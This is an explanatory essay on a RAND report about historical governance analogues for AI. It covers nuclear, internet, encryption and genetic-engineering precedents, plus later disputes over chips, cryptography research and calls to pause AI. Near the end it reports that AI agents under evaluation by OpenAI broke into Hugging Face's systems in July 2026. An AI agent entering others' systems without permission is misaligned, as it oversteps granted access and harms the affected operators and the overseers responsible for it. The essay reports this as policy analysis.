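# RAND's study of historical governance analogues for AI

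## What the report compares and what it concludes

Michael J. D. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) examines how governments, companies and scientists set rules for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and which of those rules might work for artificial intelligence (AI). Vermeer opens with the question "What is AI like?" and answers at the end that it "is like all these examples, and none of them". In between, he works out the conditions under which each technology would be a useful *governance analogue*, an earlier technology whose rules and institutions one can compare with those proposed for AI.

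RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published Vermeer's report on 19 August 2024. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND who trained as a chemist, studies the security risks of new technologies. He developed the text from a presentation for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which worked on *dual-use* technologies, those with both civilian and military applications. RAND now has a Center on AI, Security, and Technology that builds on this work. The report was the first publication of a project named "What Is AI Like?" after the report's opening question.

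Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work. RAND explains in *How We're Funded* that government bodies sponsor most of its research, and that it uses gifts for questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Vermeer does not name the donors. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists a $6 million gift from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with risks from advanced AI. RAND's president allocated that gift to the same center in August 2024, but nothing connects it to this report.

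### The proposals of 2023

The question mattered in practice because, as Vermeer notes, people were already using their answers to justify particular ways of governing AI. ChatGPT had brought AI to policymakers' attention. During 2023 the US government issued a broad executive order on AI and tightened export controls on the chips needed to train the most advanced models. Outside government, three groups made proposals that drew, openly or not, on older technologies.

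The earliest came in March, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a *moratorium*. Vermeer uses that word for a temporary halt to a kind of research, whereas people presume a ban to be permanent. As a precedent, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) after halting some of their own experiments.

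In October the signatories of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* took nearly the opposite position. They granted that people can abuse openly available models, but held that public access and scrutiny make a technology safer. Most of these are *open-weight models*, whose *model weights* (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) anyone may download. Anyone with a copy can run the model. The signatories also wanted to lower the *barriers to entry*, the money, expertise and equipment that a newcomer needs to compete. Vermeer reads this as a call to govern AI by the *norms* of the internet. Norms are shared expectations about how people should develop and use a technology, whether or not they are law. He concedes that the signatories do not mention the internet in the statement.

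The nuclear comparison is most closely associated with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for military diversion. Its AI counterpart would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Altman and his colleagues thought this might work because an authority could track computing power and energy use. Below the threshold they wanted no licences or audits, and they judged the risks of 2023's systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The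 post therefore used nuclear technology as the analogue above the threshold and the internet as the analogue below it, which is close to how Vermeer would later divide the problem.

Vermeer cites a speech that Altman gave in Abu Dhabi two weeks later. According to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), an Associated Press story, Altman used the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guard rails around a very dangerous technology. He added that AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast".

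Sam Altman has kept the comparison with the IAEA. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* covered an October 2026 staff meeting at which he discussed ways to develop AI safely. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that story, he leaned towards an IAEA-like regulator over a merger of the main labs, and rejected outright a single company so far ahead that it could stop its rivals. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Checking compliance is a large part of the IAEA's work, but Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would do it.

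### Method and themes

Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to apply parts of their governance to AI, and also because they differ enough to yield a variety of lessons. The first reason applies less to encryption, which he includes mostly as a warning. He pairs nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering each with a proposal from 2023, but he names nobody in his introduction who wants to treat AI as the US government once treated encryption.

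He compares the four technologies only with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, as ChatGPT does. He treats a "technology", including generative AI, as a family of devices, systems and technical knowledge whose members may need different rules. For each of the four technologies, he gives a short history of its governance, mostly from the Second World War onwards, and assesses how that governance turned out. He then lists the technology's similarities to AI and its differences from it. He works from published histories and policy documents, collects no new data, and does not claim that his histories are complete.

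Vermeer defines a *governance failure* as an outcome that most people regard as adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. The birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018 qualifies, since the scientist responsible broke Chinese regulations. The term excludes harm that breaks no rule, however serious, so it would leave out a good deal of possible damage from a technology as lightly regulated as generative AI was in 2023.

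One of the three themes that run through the histories is sustained consensus on norms. Vermeer emphasizes "sustained" because a set of rules can work while the people under it accept its purpose, then stop working when they no longer do. He attributes the decline of American encryption policy to such a loss of agreement.

Another is the difference between physical and nonphysical assets. A *physical asset* is a material thing that a technology depends on and that someone can count, watch or withhold, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. A *nonphysical asset* is knowledge, code or data that people can copy with almost no effort, such as an encryption algorithm or a model's weights. Vermeer considers nonphysical assets far harder to govern. Governments classify secrets and protect intellectual property, but he calls such tools "often necessary but not sufficient". In his view, the regimes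 that work concentrate on things that inspectors can find.

The last theme is *public-private partnership*, in which government and companies or researchers share the work of funding, standard-setting or oversight. Vermeer believes that the most consequential technologies make some partnership unavoidable, so governments do better to plan for it early. On its own, this theme adds less to his argument than the other two. Partnerships matter mainly because he expects norms to form within them, since a body that both sides trust can gather the views of researchers and companies and turn them into guidelines.

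### The four technologies side by side

Vermeer condenses the comparison into a table of the characteristics that he considers most relevant to governance. Its content is as follows.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses a risk to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (see below) |
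| Barriers to entry | High | Falling over time | Not high | Not high |
| Depends on physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries need context. Genetic engineering is marked "No" for dual use, but Vermeer explains in a footnote that he is describing biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar conference. Both the technology and the threats have changed since then, he writes, so any lessons from it "will necessarily be quite nuanced". He also sets aside biological weapons as a separate subject with its own international prohibition, which leaves recombinant DNA and *germline editing*, the alteration of embryos in ways that their descendants inherit.

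The "No" for risk under the internet likewise makes most sense as a judgement about its early years. Vermeer writes that the internet's developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start, but that concerns about human safety and national security came much later. Encryption gets a "No" for controllable assets because, although it runs on computers as AI does, it consists of algorithms, software and know-how, which a government cannot easily control. Genetic engineering gets a "Yes" because the work nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, and strict laws on handling them were already in place.

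The table has no column for AI because, Vermeer says, AI has many forms, each with its own users, costs and risks, and the right way to govern it depends on characteristics it will have in the future. His text still gives some of the information that column would contain. He calls AI dual use and says that, like nuclear technology, it has an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise. He reports that AI researchers have not reached an agreement about risk comparable to the geneticists'. The end products of AI development are digital, and he leaves open whether any physical asset could serve the same purpose in controlling AI that fissile material serves in nuclear control. If none can, he says, the nuclear model will be of limited use.

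### Three scenarios

Since he cannot fill in the column, Vermeer describes three ways it might turn out and attaches advice to each.

Suppose that AI poses serious risks of broad harm, that acquiring and using it takes substantial resources, and that it depends on physical assets which someone can monitor and control. Elements of nuclear governance may then be useful. Dual use matters a great deal in this case. Vermeer means by this that the government's stake in military advantage and human safety is very large compared with its stake in commercial benefits. (He admits in a footnote that the same conditions could describe self-driving vehicles, and suggests that someone study those too.)

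The conditions are still not enough without agreement. A shared wish to avoid certain disasters might bring even adversaries to accept common rules, but Vermeer doubts that "speculative or ambiguous" risks can produce such agreement, and thinks specialists may have to explain AI's dangers more clearly. If all parties did agree, "something like an 'IAEA for AI'" might help. The version in OpenAI's post is mostly about inspection and restriction, while Vermeer's emphasizes sharing the benefits. Other countries would need assurance that they could enjoy AI's benefits without building their own research infrastructure, since more of it might add to the danger.

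If AI development instead poses minimal risks to human safety and to the interests of governments, the internet is the better guide, and the state has a modest role. It could fund promising work that lacks commercial backing, or sustain research when private investment stops. It might have to intervene to protect user privacy or address systematic bias in automated decisions. Vermeer says governments would ideally delegate the rest to private organisations that set standards by consensus, as the internet's engineers do. He adds that the AI industry would first have to form communities capable of governing themselves in that way.

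The hardest case combines substantial risk with low barriers to entry. The cheap access that Mozilla's signatories hoped for is part of the problem here. Governments might be tempted to impose strict controls, and Vermeer allows that they can probably always find some hardware to regulate. But controlling hardware may no longer be effective if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, without specialised chips. The same kind of AI could therefore meet the nuclear conditions when it is new and fail them some years later because computing has become cheaper.

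For this case he warns against repeating encryption policy, in which the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and set national security against the interests of the US software industry. He writes that policymakers should be wary of any mechanism that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He prefers the example of genetic engineering, where researchers raised the alarm themselves and trusted institutions helped them agree on guidelines. In the United States he would look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the National Academies, and internationally to a body like the World Health Organization. He cautions that agreement on some uses of AI may prove impossible, especially where people differ over ethics as well as safety.

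## Controlling materials and controlling information: nuclear technology and encryption

Vermeer's preference for physical controls implies that nuclear-style governance will suit AI only if AI depends on a physical asset that governments can withhold. The reasoning is that successful regimes mainly control physical things, and AI's end products are digital.

His evidence that physical controls work best comes mostly from two histories. Nuclear technology is the success, and encryption is the failure.

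### Nuclear technology

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and all related technical information. The Act also banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, although some American policymakers had expected the monopoly to last indefinitely. Vermeer concludes that the loss of a secret is irreversible, and that a determined country can reach the same result through its own research. He thinks a monopoly over the most advanced AI might be just as unrealistic.

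Washington also offered to share control through the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. Inspectors could have counted uranium in 1946 much as they did later, so a physical asset to control was not enough to produce a working regime.

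By the 1960s, American policymakers expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. President John F. Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Dozens of states could have acquired them, but only ten ever have, and South Africa has since dismantled its arsenal.

Governments built most of the controls between the 1950s and the 1990s, and nearly all of them apply to things that outsiders can observe:

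- **Materials.** The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons followed the IAEA in 1968. From 1974 a group of supplier countries restrained transfers of nuclear materials.
- **Tests.** A 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests. Governments signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has never come into force.
- **Delivery systems.** Since 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime has restricted trade in missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

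The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the ten nuclear states does not measure how well these controls worked, because some countries had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons, such as the cost of a weapons programme or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States spread nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Vermeer accepts that this policy probably accelerated proliferation, though it also produced much of today's system for preventing it.

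He also believes that agreement came more easily for nuclear weapons than it will for AI, because the danger was so concrete. People had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then films of much larger test explosions, and later Chernobyl. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, however, the historian Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the two bombings convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority. Even then, Eisenhower's proposal was partly an attempt to make nuclear development look legitimate and to draw attention away from its military side.

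If Röhrlich is right, the lack of an AI Hiroshima matters less than Vermeer suggests, but a visible AI disaster would not quickly produce a treaty. She adds that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones available. She also rejects the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, since most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay.

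### Encryption

Until the 1970s, the Department of Defense handled almost all encryption in the United States because hardly anyone else needed it. Then computer networks gave companies a reason to protect their data, and academics with government funding invented *public key cryptography*. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. With public key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message using a key that the recipient has published, and only the recipient has the matching key to decrypt it. This let strangers exchange encrypted messages, which made strong encryption useful for commerce.

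The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, feared that these methods would spread abroad and make its work harder. After failing to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, it turned to the rules on arms exports. In Vermeer's account, the agency told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, that a symposium on cryptography would violate those rules. The press portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

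In 1979 the agency instead joined the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education in consulting academics about their concerns. The two sides came to agree that the government had a legitimate need to review some cryptography research, and that this review should have limits. Vermeer credits the early success of encryption policy to that agreement.

Over the next two decades, the government classified encryption products as munitions, and companies had to pass a national security review to export them. Products with strong encryption generally failed the review unless they allowed for *key escrow*, in which a decryption key is kept for authorised requests. Meanwhile, banks, online shops and health care providers began to depend on encryption. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors that did not face these rules, and felt that the government had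 excluded them from its decisions.

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that the advantages of wider use of cryptography "outweigh the disadvantages" and that US policy did not meet society's needs. New legislation and court cases about free speech then made the export controls on encryption harder to enforce, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

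The export rules were meant to protect national security, but they weakened the security of Americans and their allies, and some of the damage outlasted the rules. Since exported products could use only weak encryption, engineers wrote standards that offered a weak "export-grade" option alongside the strong one, and the option stayed in widely used software for years. In 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker positioned between a browser and a website force both to use export-grade keys that modern computers could break. Vermeer also connects export-grade encryption with weaknesses that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that public safety organisations use in many countries.

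The record of encryption controls is more mixed than Vermeer suggests when he treats it as a clear example of how hard it is to govern nonphysical assets. He thinks the controls "very likely" limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, so the government did slow the spread of information for about two decades, though with major downsides. The controls failed mainly against motivated users, who were probably the people the NSA worried about most.

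The encryption controls may have collapsed because people can copy software, or because companies and academics stopped supporting them. Vermeer accepts both explanations, and the history does not show which mattered more, because support fell as the software spread. If the loss of support was the main cause, rules on AI model weights might hold for as long as the companies that own the weights agree with them.

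### Chips and model weights

Advanced chips are usually proposed as AI's counterpart to uranium. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and very few companies can make them. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the case for controlling these chips, an approach called *compute governance*, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

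*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a June 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips are not similar enough to uranium for the nuclear analogy to hold. Its central objection is that AI has no *excludable* input, meaning one that suppliers can reliably keep from others. The commentary grants that the supply chain is narrow. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, it relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and NVIDIA dominates chip design. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of NVIDIA's chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of AI but not stop it.

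Smuggling is a problem, but it does not settle whether export controls on AI chips can work. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Donald Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell the H200, one of the chips in that case, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% share. Nuclear suppliers have also disagreed about exports, but they never faced commercial pressure against controls from a mass market of this size.

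AI Frontiers' second objection is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. This partly weakens the commentary's first objection because, if it is right, leaks matter less for chips than for uranium. Smuggling enough uranium for one bomb defeats the control system, while a thousand smuggled chips give the buyer a small fraction of what a leading developer owns. The commentary also raises a different difficulty that follows from AI's gradual value. If slightly older, freely available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, governments gain little by restricting the hardware for the best ones.

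A central question in the dispute is therefore how much the best hardware still matters. In late 2026 it mattered a good deal for at least one dangerous capability. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), leading AI companies had told the US government that they had not broken commonly used encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. That supports controls on large concentrations of chips, at least for a capability that is new and requires a lot of computation.

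Controls on chips would also need a way to check that countries comply. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how inspectors had verified nuclear agreements and whether they could do the same for AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips. He judged that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be comparable to those that nuclear arms control had overcome. That preparation would be considerable, because inspectors would need ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing commercial or military secrets, and governments would have to start building a verification system before they urgently needed one.

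Chips also differ from uranium in a way that better inspection would not change. Each bomb contains fissile material, so a country needs more to build another, whereas a trained model can be copied without the chips that produced it. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Controlling chips can slow the creation of a dangerous model and limit how many copies people run, but it cannot recall weights that are already public.

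The US government has tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of some of the most advanced closed models, whose developers had not published them, but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it, saying that the rule would stifle American innovation and burden companies. Nobody therefore learned whether the licences would have worked. They would have covered the easier part of the problem, because companies with closed models already have commercial reasons to guard their weights.

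These difficulties also apply to the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. It proposes instead adapting existing bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but a weaker one against OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which covered only systems above a high threshold. Such an agency could be useful as long as the most dangerous systems need large data centres.

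### The cryptography dispute of 2026

In late 2026 the NSA again tried to limit cryptography research outside the government, this time at AI companies. That summer the companies were still publishing such work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks its researchers found using an AI model, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

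VandeHei reports that from the summer onwards Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had complied. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that all three had. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November.

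On 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but denied any "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the new post-quantum standards did not share them. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's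 view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA is considering going further. According to Geo News, proposed rules it has shared with the companies would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

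As in the 1970s, the agency began by pressuring researchers outside the government and looked to tools meant for other purposes. In the 1970s these were arms export rules, and now they are security clearances. Clearances are normal for private employees doing sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Researchers are frustrated again, and the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

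The NSA now wants to restrict information about weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on. In the 1970s it wanted to limit methods for protecting messages, and the later export controls applied to products that used them. Publishing a better way to encrypt helps anyone who wants privacy, but publishing a weakness helps attackers until users have replaced the faulty system. The public therefore has a reason to want some secrecy, which it did not have fifty years ago. The NSA's interests are still mixed because it also breaks codes, and early knowledge of a weakness would help it spy as well as defend.

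The companies' attitude is also different, since they reported the weaknesses themselves and Sam Altman said that "who sees what when" was for the government to decide. Both sides seem to accept secrecy about particular findings, but they may disagree about halting the search for more, and the consensus could fail over that, as it did over encryption exports. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that stopping the research is "unwise and it won't work anyway". He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not.

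The government does have one advantage that it lacked in the 1970s, when a mathematician could work on public key cryptography with very little equipment. The discoveries of 2026 came from a few companies with enormous computing resources. Secrecy also has to last only until people have replaced the vulnerable encryption, although an adversary who has recorded old messages could still decrypt them later. But secrecy may not last that long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. One of Reuters' sources pointed to estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones.

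## Building agreement on rules: the internet and genetic engineering

A government that cannot restrict access to knowledge depends largely on the cooperation of the people who have it. Vermeer thinks they cooperate only while they share the norms behind the rules, as the history of encryption suggests. He also thinks they usually need a body they trust to write those norms down. His examples of success are the early internet and the first years of genetic engineering.

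### The internet

The internet grew out of efforts to let separately designed computer networks exchange data. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed the basic ideas independently in the 1960s. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the details of TCP/IP, the common rules that networks still use to exchange data. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the early research. The government also funded test networks through the 1970s and was an important early customer for systems that a private buyer would have found too risky.

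The government left the design to the engineers. They circulated their ideas in documents called Requests for Comment, which anyone could read and criticise. This process was far more open and informal than the procedures of older bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Engineers still develop internet standards this way, often through a private organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

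In the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran NSFNET, a backbone network that connected research institutions. It told its regional networks to find commercial customers, which lowered costs, and it encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks. In 1995 the foundation stopped funding NSFNET and private companies took over the infrastructure. Vermeer thinks this history may be the best case for a public-private partnership led by the private sector.

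Leaving internet standards to engineers reduced the US government's ability to protect its own interests. At one point US officials asked the IETF to change its protocols so that authorities could lawfully gain access to communications. The IETF refused, in Vermeer's account because it believed the change would weaken security and privacy, lead to more crime and burden developers. The government kept some influence through the equipment the internet runs on, but deliberately did not try to control the standards directly. The consensus on standards was durable, but it was among engineers and did not have to include what the government wanted.

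The internet is also an unusually easy case for rules based on agreement. A network that ignores TCP/IP cannot exchange data with the others, so its operator has a reason to comply regardless of their views on openness. AI safety rules lack this advantage, because a company that skips a test may get its model to market sooner. Such rules probably need more enforcement than internet standards did.

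Vermeer also uses the internet to illustrate the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change its design easily but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, changing the design has become difficult and expensive.

The example is the Domain Name System, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers originally sent their requests for these addresses unencrypted, so whoever ran a network could see which sites its users wanted and block them. A different original design might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments. Vermeer suggests that people with other perspectives might have foreseen some risks, but that their choices would have had drawbacks too. He does not conclude that governments should have kept more control.

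The internet's designers could leave such problems for later because the early internet posed no obvious threat to human safety or national security. But people have worried about the dangers of AI since the field began. Vermeer therefore wants those who favour internet-style openness for AI to explain how it would deal with serious risks, and with rival countries that do not share its norms. He thinks international competition might be the greatest source of risk from AI development.

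### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that modified microbes could spread and cause cancer in people. Many leading researchers stopped their own experiments and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. A small committee of scientists then recommended a voluntary, worldwide moratorium on certain experiments until researchers better understood the hazards, and an international meeting to discuss those hazards. Some critics called the moratorium overcautious or sensational. According to the biochemist Paul Berg, academic and industrial laboratories everywhere still observed it, but Berg led the committee and was not a neutral source.

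The meeting took place in 1975 at Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, California. Its roughly 140 participants included lawyers, journalists and government officials as well as scientists. The participants, including five Soviet scientists, agreed that research should resume under specific restrictions. US guidelines soon reflected their recommendations, and guidelines that the National Institutes of Health published in the 1990s still included elements of them.

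Vermeer credits this success to several conditions. The researchers formed a fairly small community with shared values. They kept to a narrow set of technical questions about safety, on which evidence could lead them to agree. They also agreed that the risks were real, even when they disagreed about what to do. It probably helped that everyone understood that the halt was temporary.

Scientists tried a similar approach with germline editing, with much less success. By 2013 they had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a more precise tool for editing genes, which made it possible to alter human embryos. Some soon called for a moratorium until people agreed on how to do this safely and ethically. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited to make them more resistant to HIV. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it. A court later sentenced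 the scientist to three years in prison.

In 2019 a group of scientists, including Berg, asked countries to voluntarily refrain from approving any clinical use of germline editing. This time many of their leading colleagues said a moratorium was unnecessary and unhelpful. The World Health Organization and the US National Academies later published reports that set out criteria for clinical trials. Neither report strictly recommended a moratorium, although Vermeer accepts that readers could interpret the academies' report as supporting one. Countries still have very different rules on germline editing.

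Vermeer attributes the difference largely to ethics. The recombinant DNA researchers could concentrate on whether an experiment was safe. The embryo debate was also about whether anyone should make inheritable changes to people at all, and more groups had a stake in the answer. Commercial interests were larger too. He cites the legal scholar Valerie Bonham's observation that safety questions often let people avoid ethical questions that seem impossible to settle. Attempts to set international rules on human reproductive cloning also failed because of ethical disagreement.

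This explanation does not fit the order of events very well. The split over a moratorium that Vermeer describes came after the births. The 2018 experiment violated Chinese regulations and went against scientists' public warnings, so the immediate problem was that nobody who knew about it acted on the existing norms. Even broad agreement may fail if one person can break the rules and colleagues stay silent. The two cases also cannot show which condition for success matters most, because germline editing involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions all at once.

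### Calls to pause AI

Vermeer infers from this history that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people first agree on the risks it is meant to address. He writes that many people, including many who wrote or signed it, promptly ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

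The letter's failure is good evidence that competing companies will not stop when an outside group asks them to. It is weaker evidence about compulsory pauses, since no government imposed the moratorium the signatories wanted as a fallback.

The institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among hundreds of public figures who signed. The statement gathered more than 50,000 signatures, and the AI Safety Newsletter described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

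The signatories called it a prohibition, but it is closer to what Vermeer calls a moratorium, because it would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Vermeer thinks people must agree about the risks before a pause can work, whereas under the statement a lack of agreement would be the reason to keep the pause in place. That may be a sensible way to treat an uncertain danger, but somebody would still have to impose the prohibition, and AI companies kept working towards superintelligence.

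### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Vermeer allows that a moratorium might have better prospects if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks from AI, though he thinks trusted organisations would still need to turn the alarm into rules. A partial test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people took the break-in as a warning of a catastrophe, though it was not one itself.

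Within days, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote to the US government asking for tools to slow AI if needed, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, described the letter more strongly, as a call to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. AFP's *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that in September he called on AI companies themselves to slow down.

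Like the biologists, these researchers were warning about their own work. But the biologists had stopped their experiments before asking for guidance, while the AI employees asked the government to create a way to slow everyone down, and their companies carried on in the meantime. Agreement about the risks had grown since 2023, including among the people a pause would affect most, but it had not led to a pause. A likely reason is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Consensus on risk may therefore be necessary, as Vermeer argues, but not sufficient.

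On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a more modest, voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

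The White House has since added some pressure. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audits could make later rules easier to enforce, but they do not slow development.

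#### The courts and Congress

On the day of the accord, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group accuses the company of violating the state's computer-access law. The group seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit".

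At a Senate hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm explained that existing law may fit such cases badly because criminal statutes traditionally require proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an AI agent acts on its own. He urged senators to consider holding companies strictly liable, meaning responsible without proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, also wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause.

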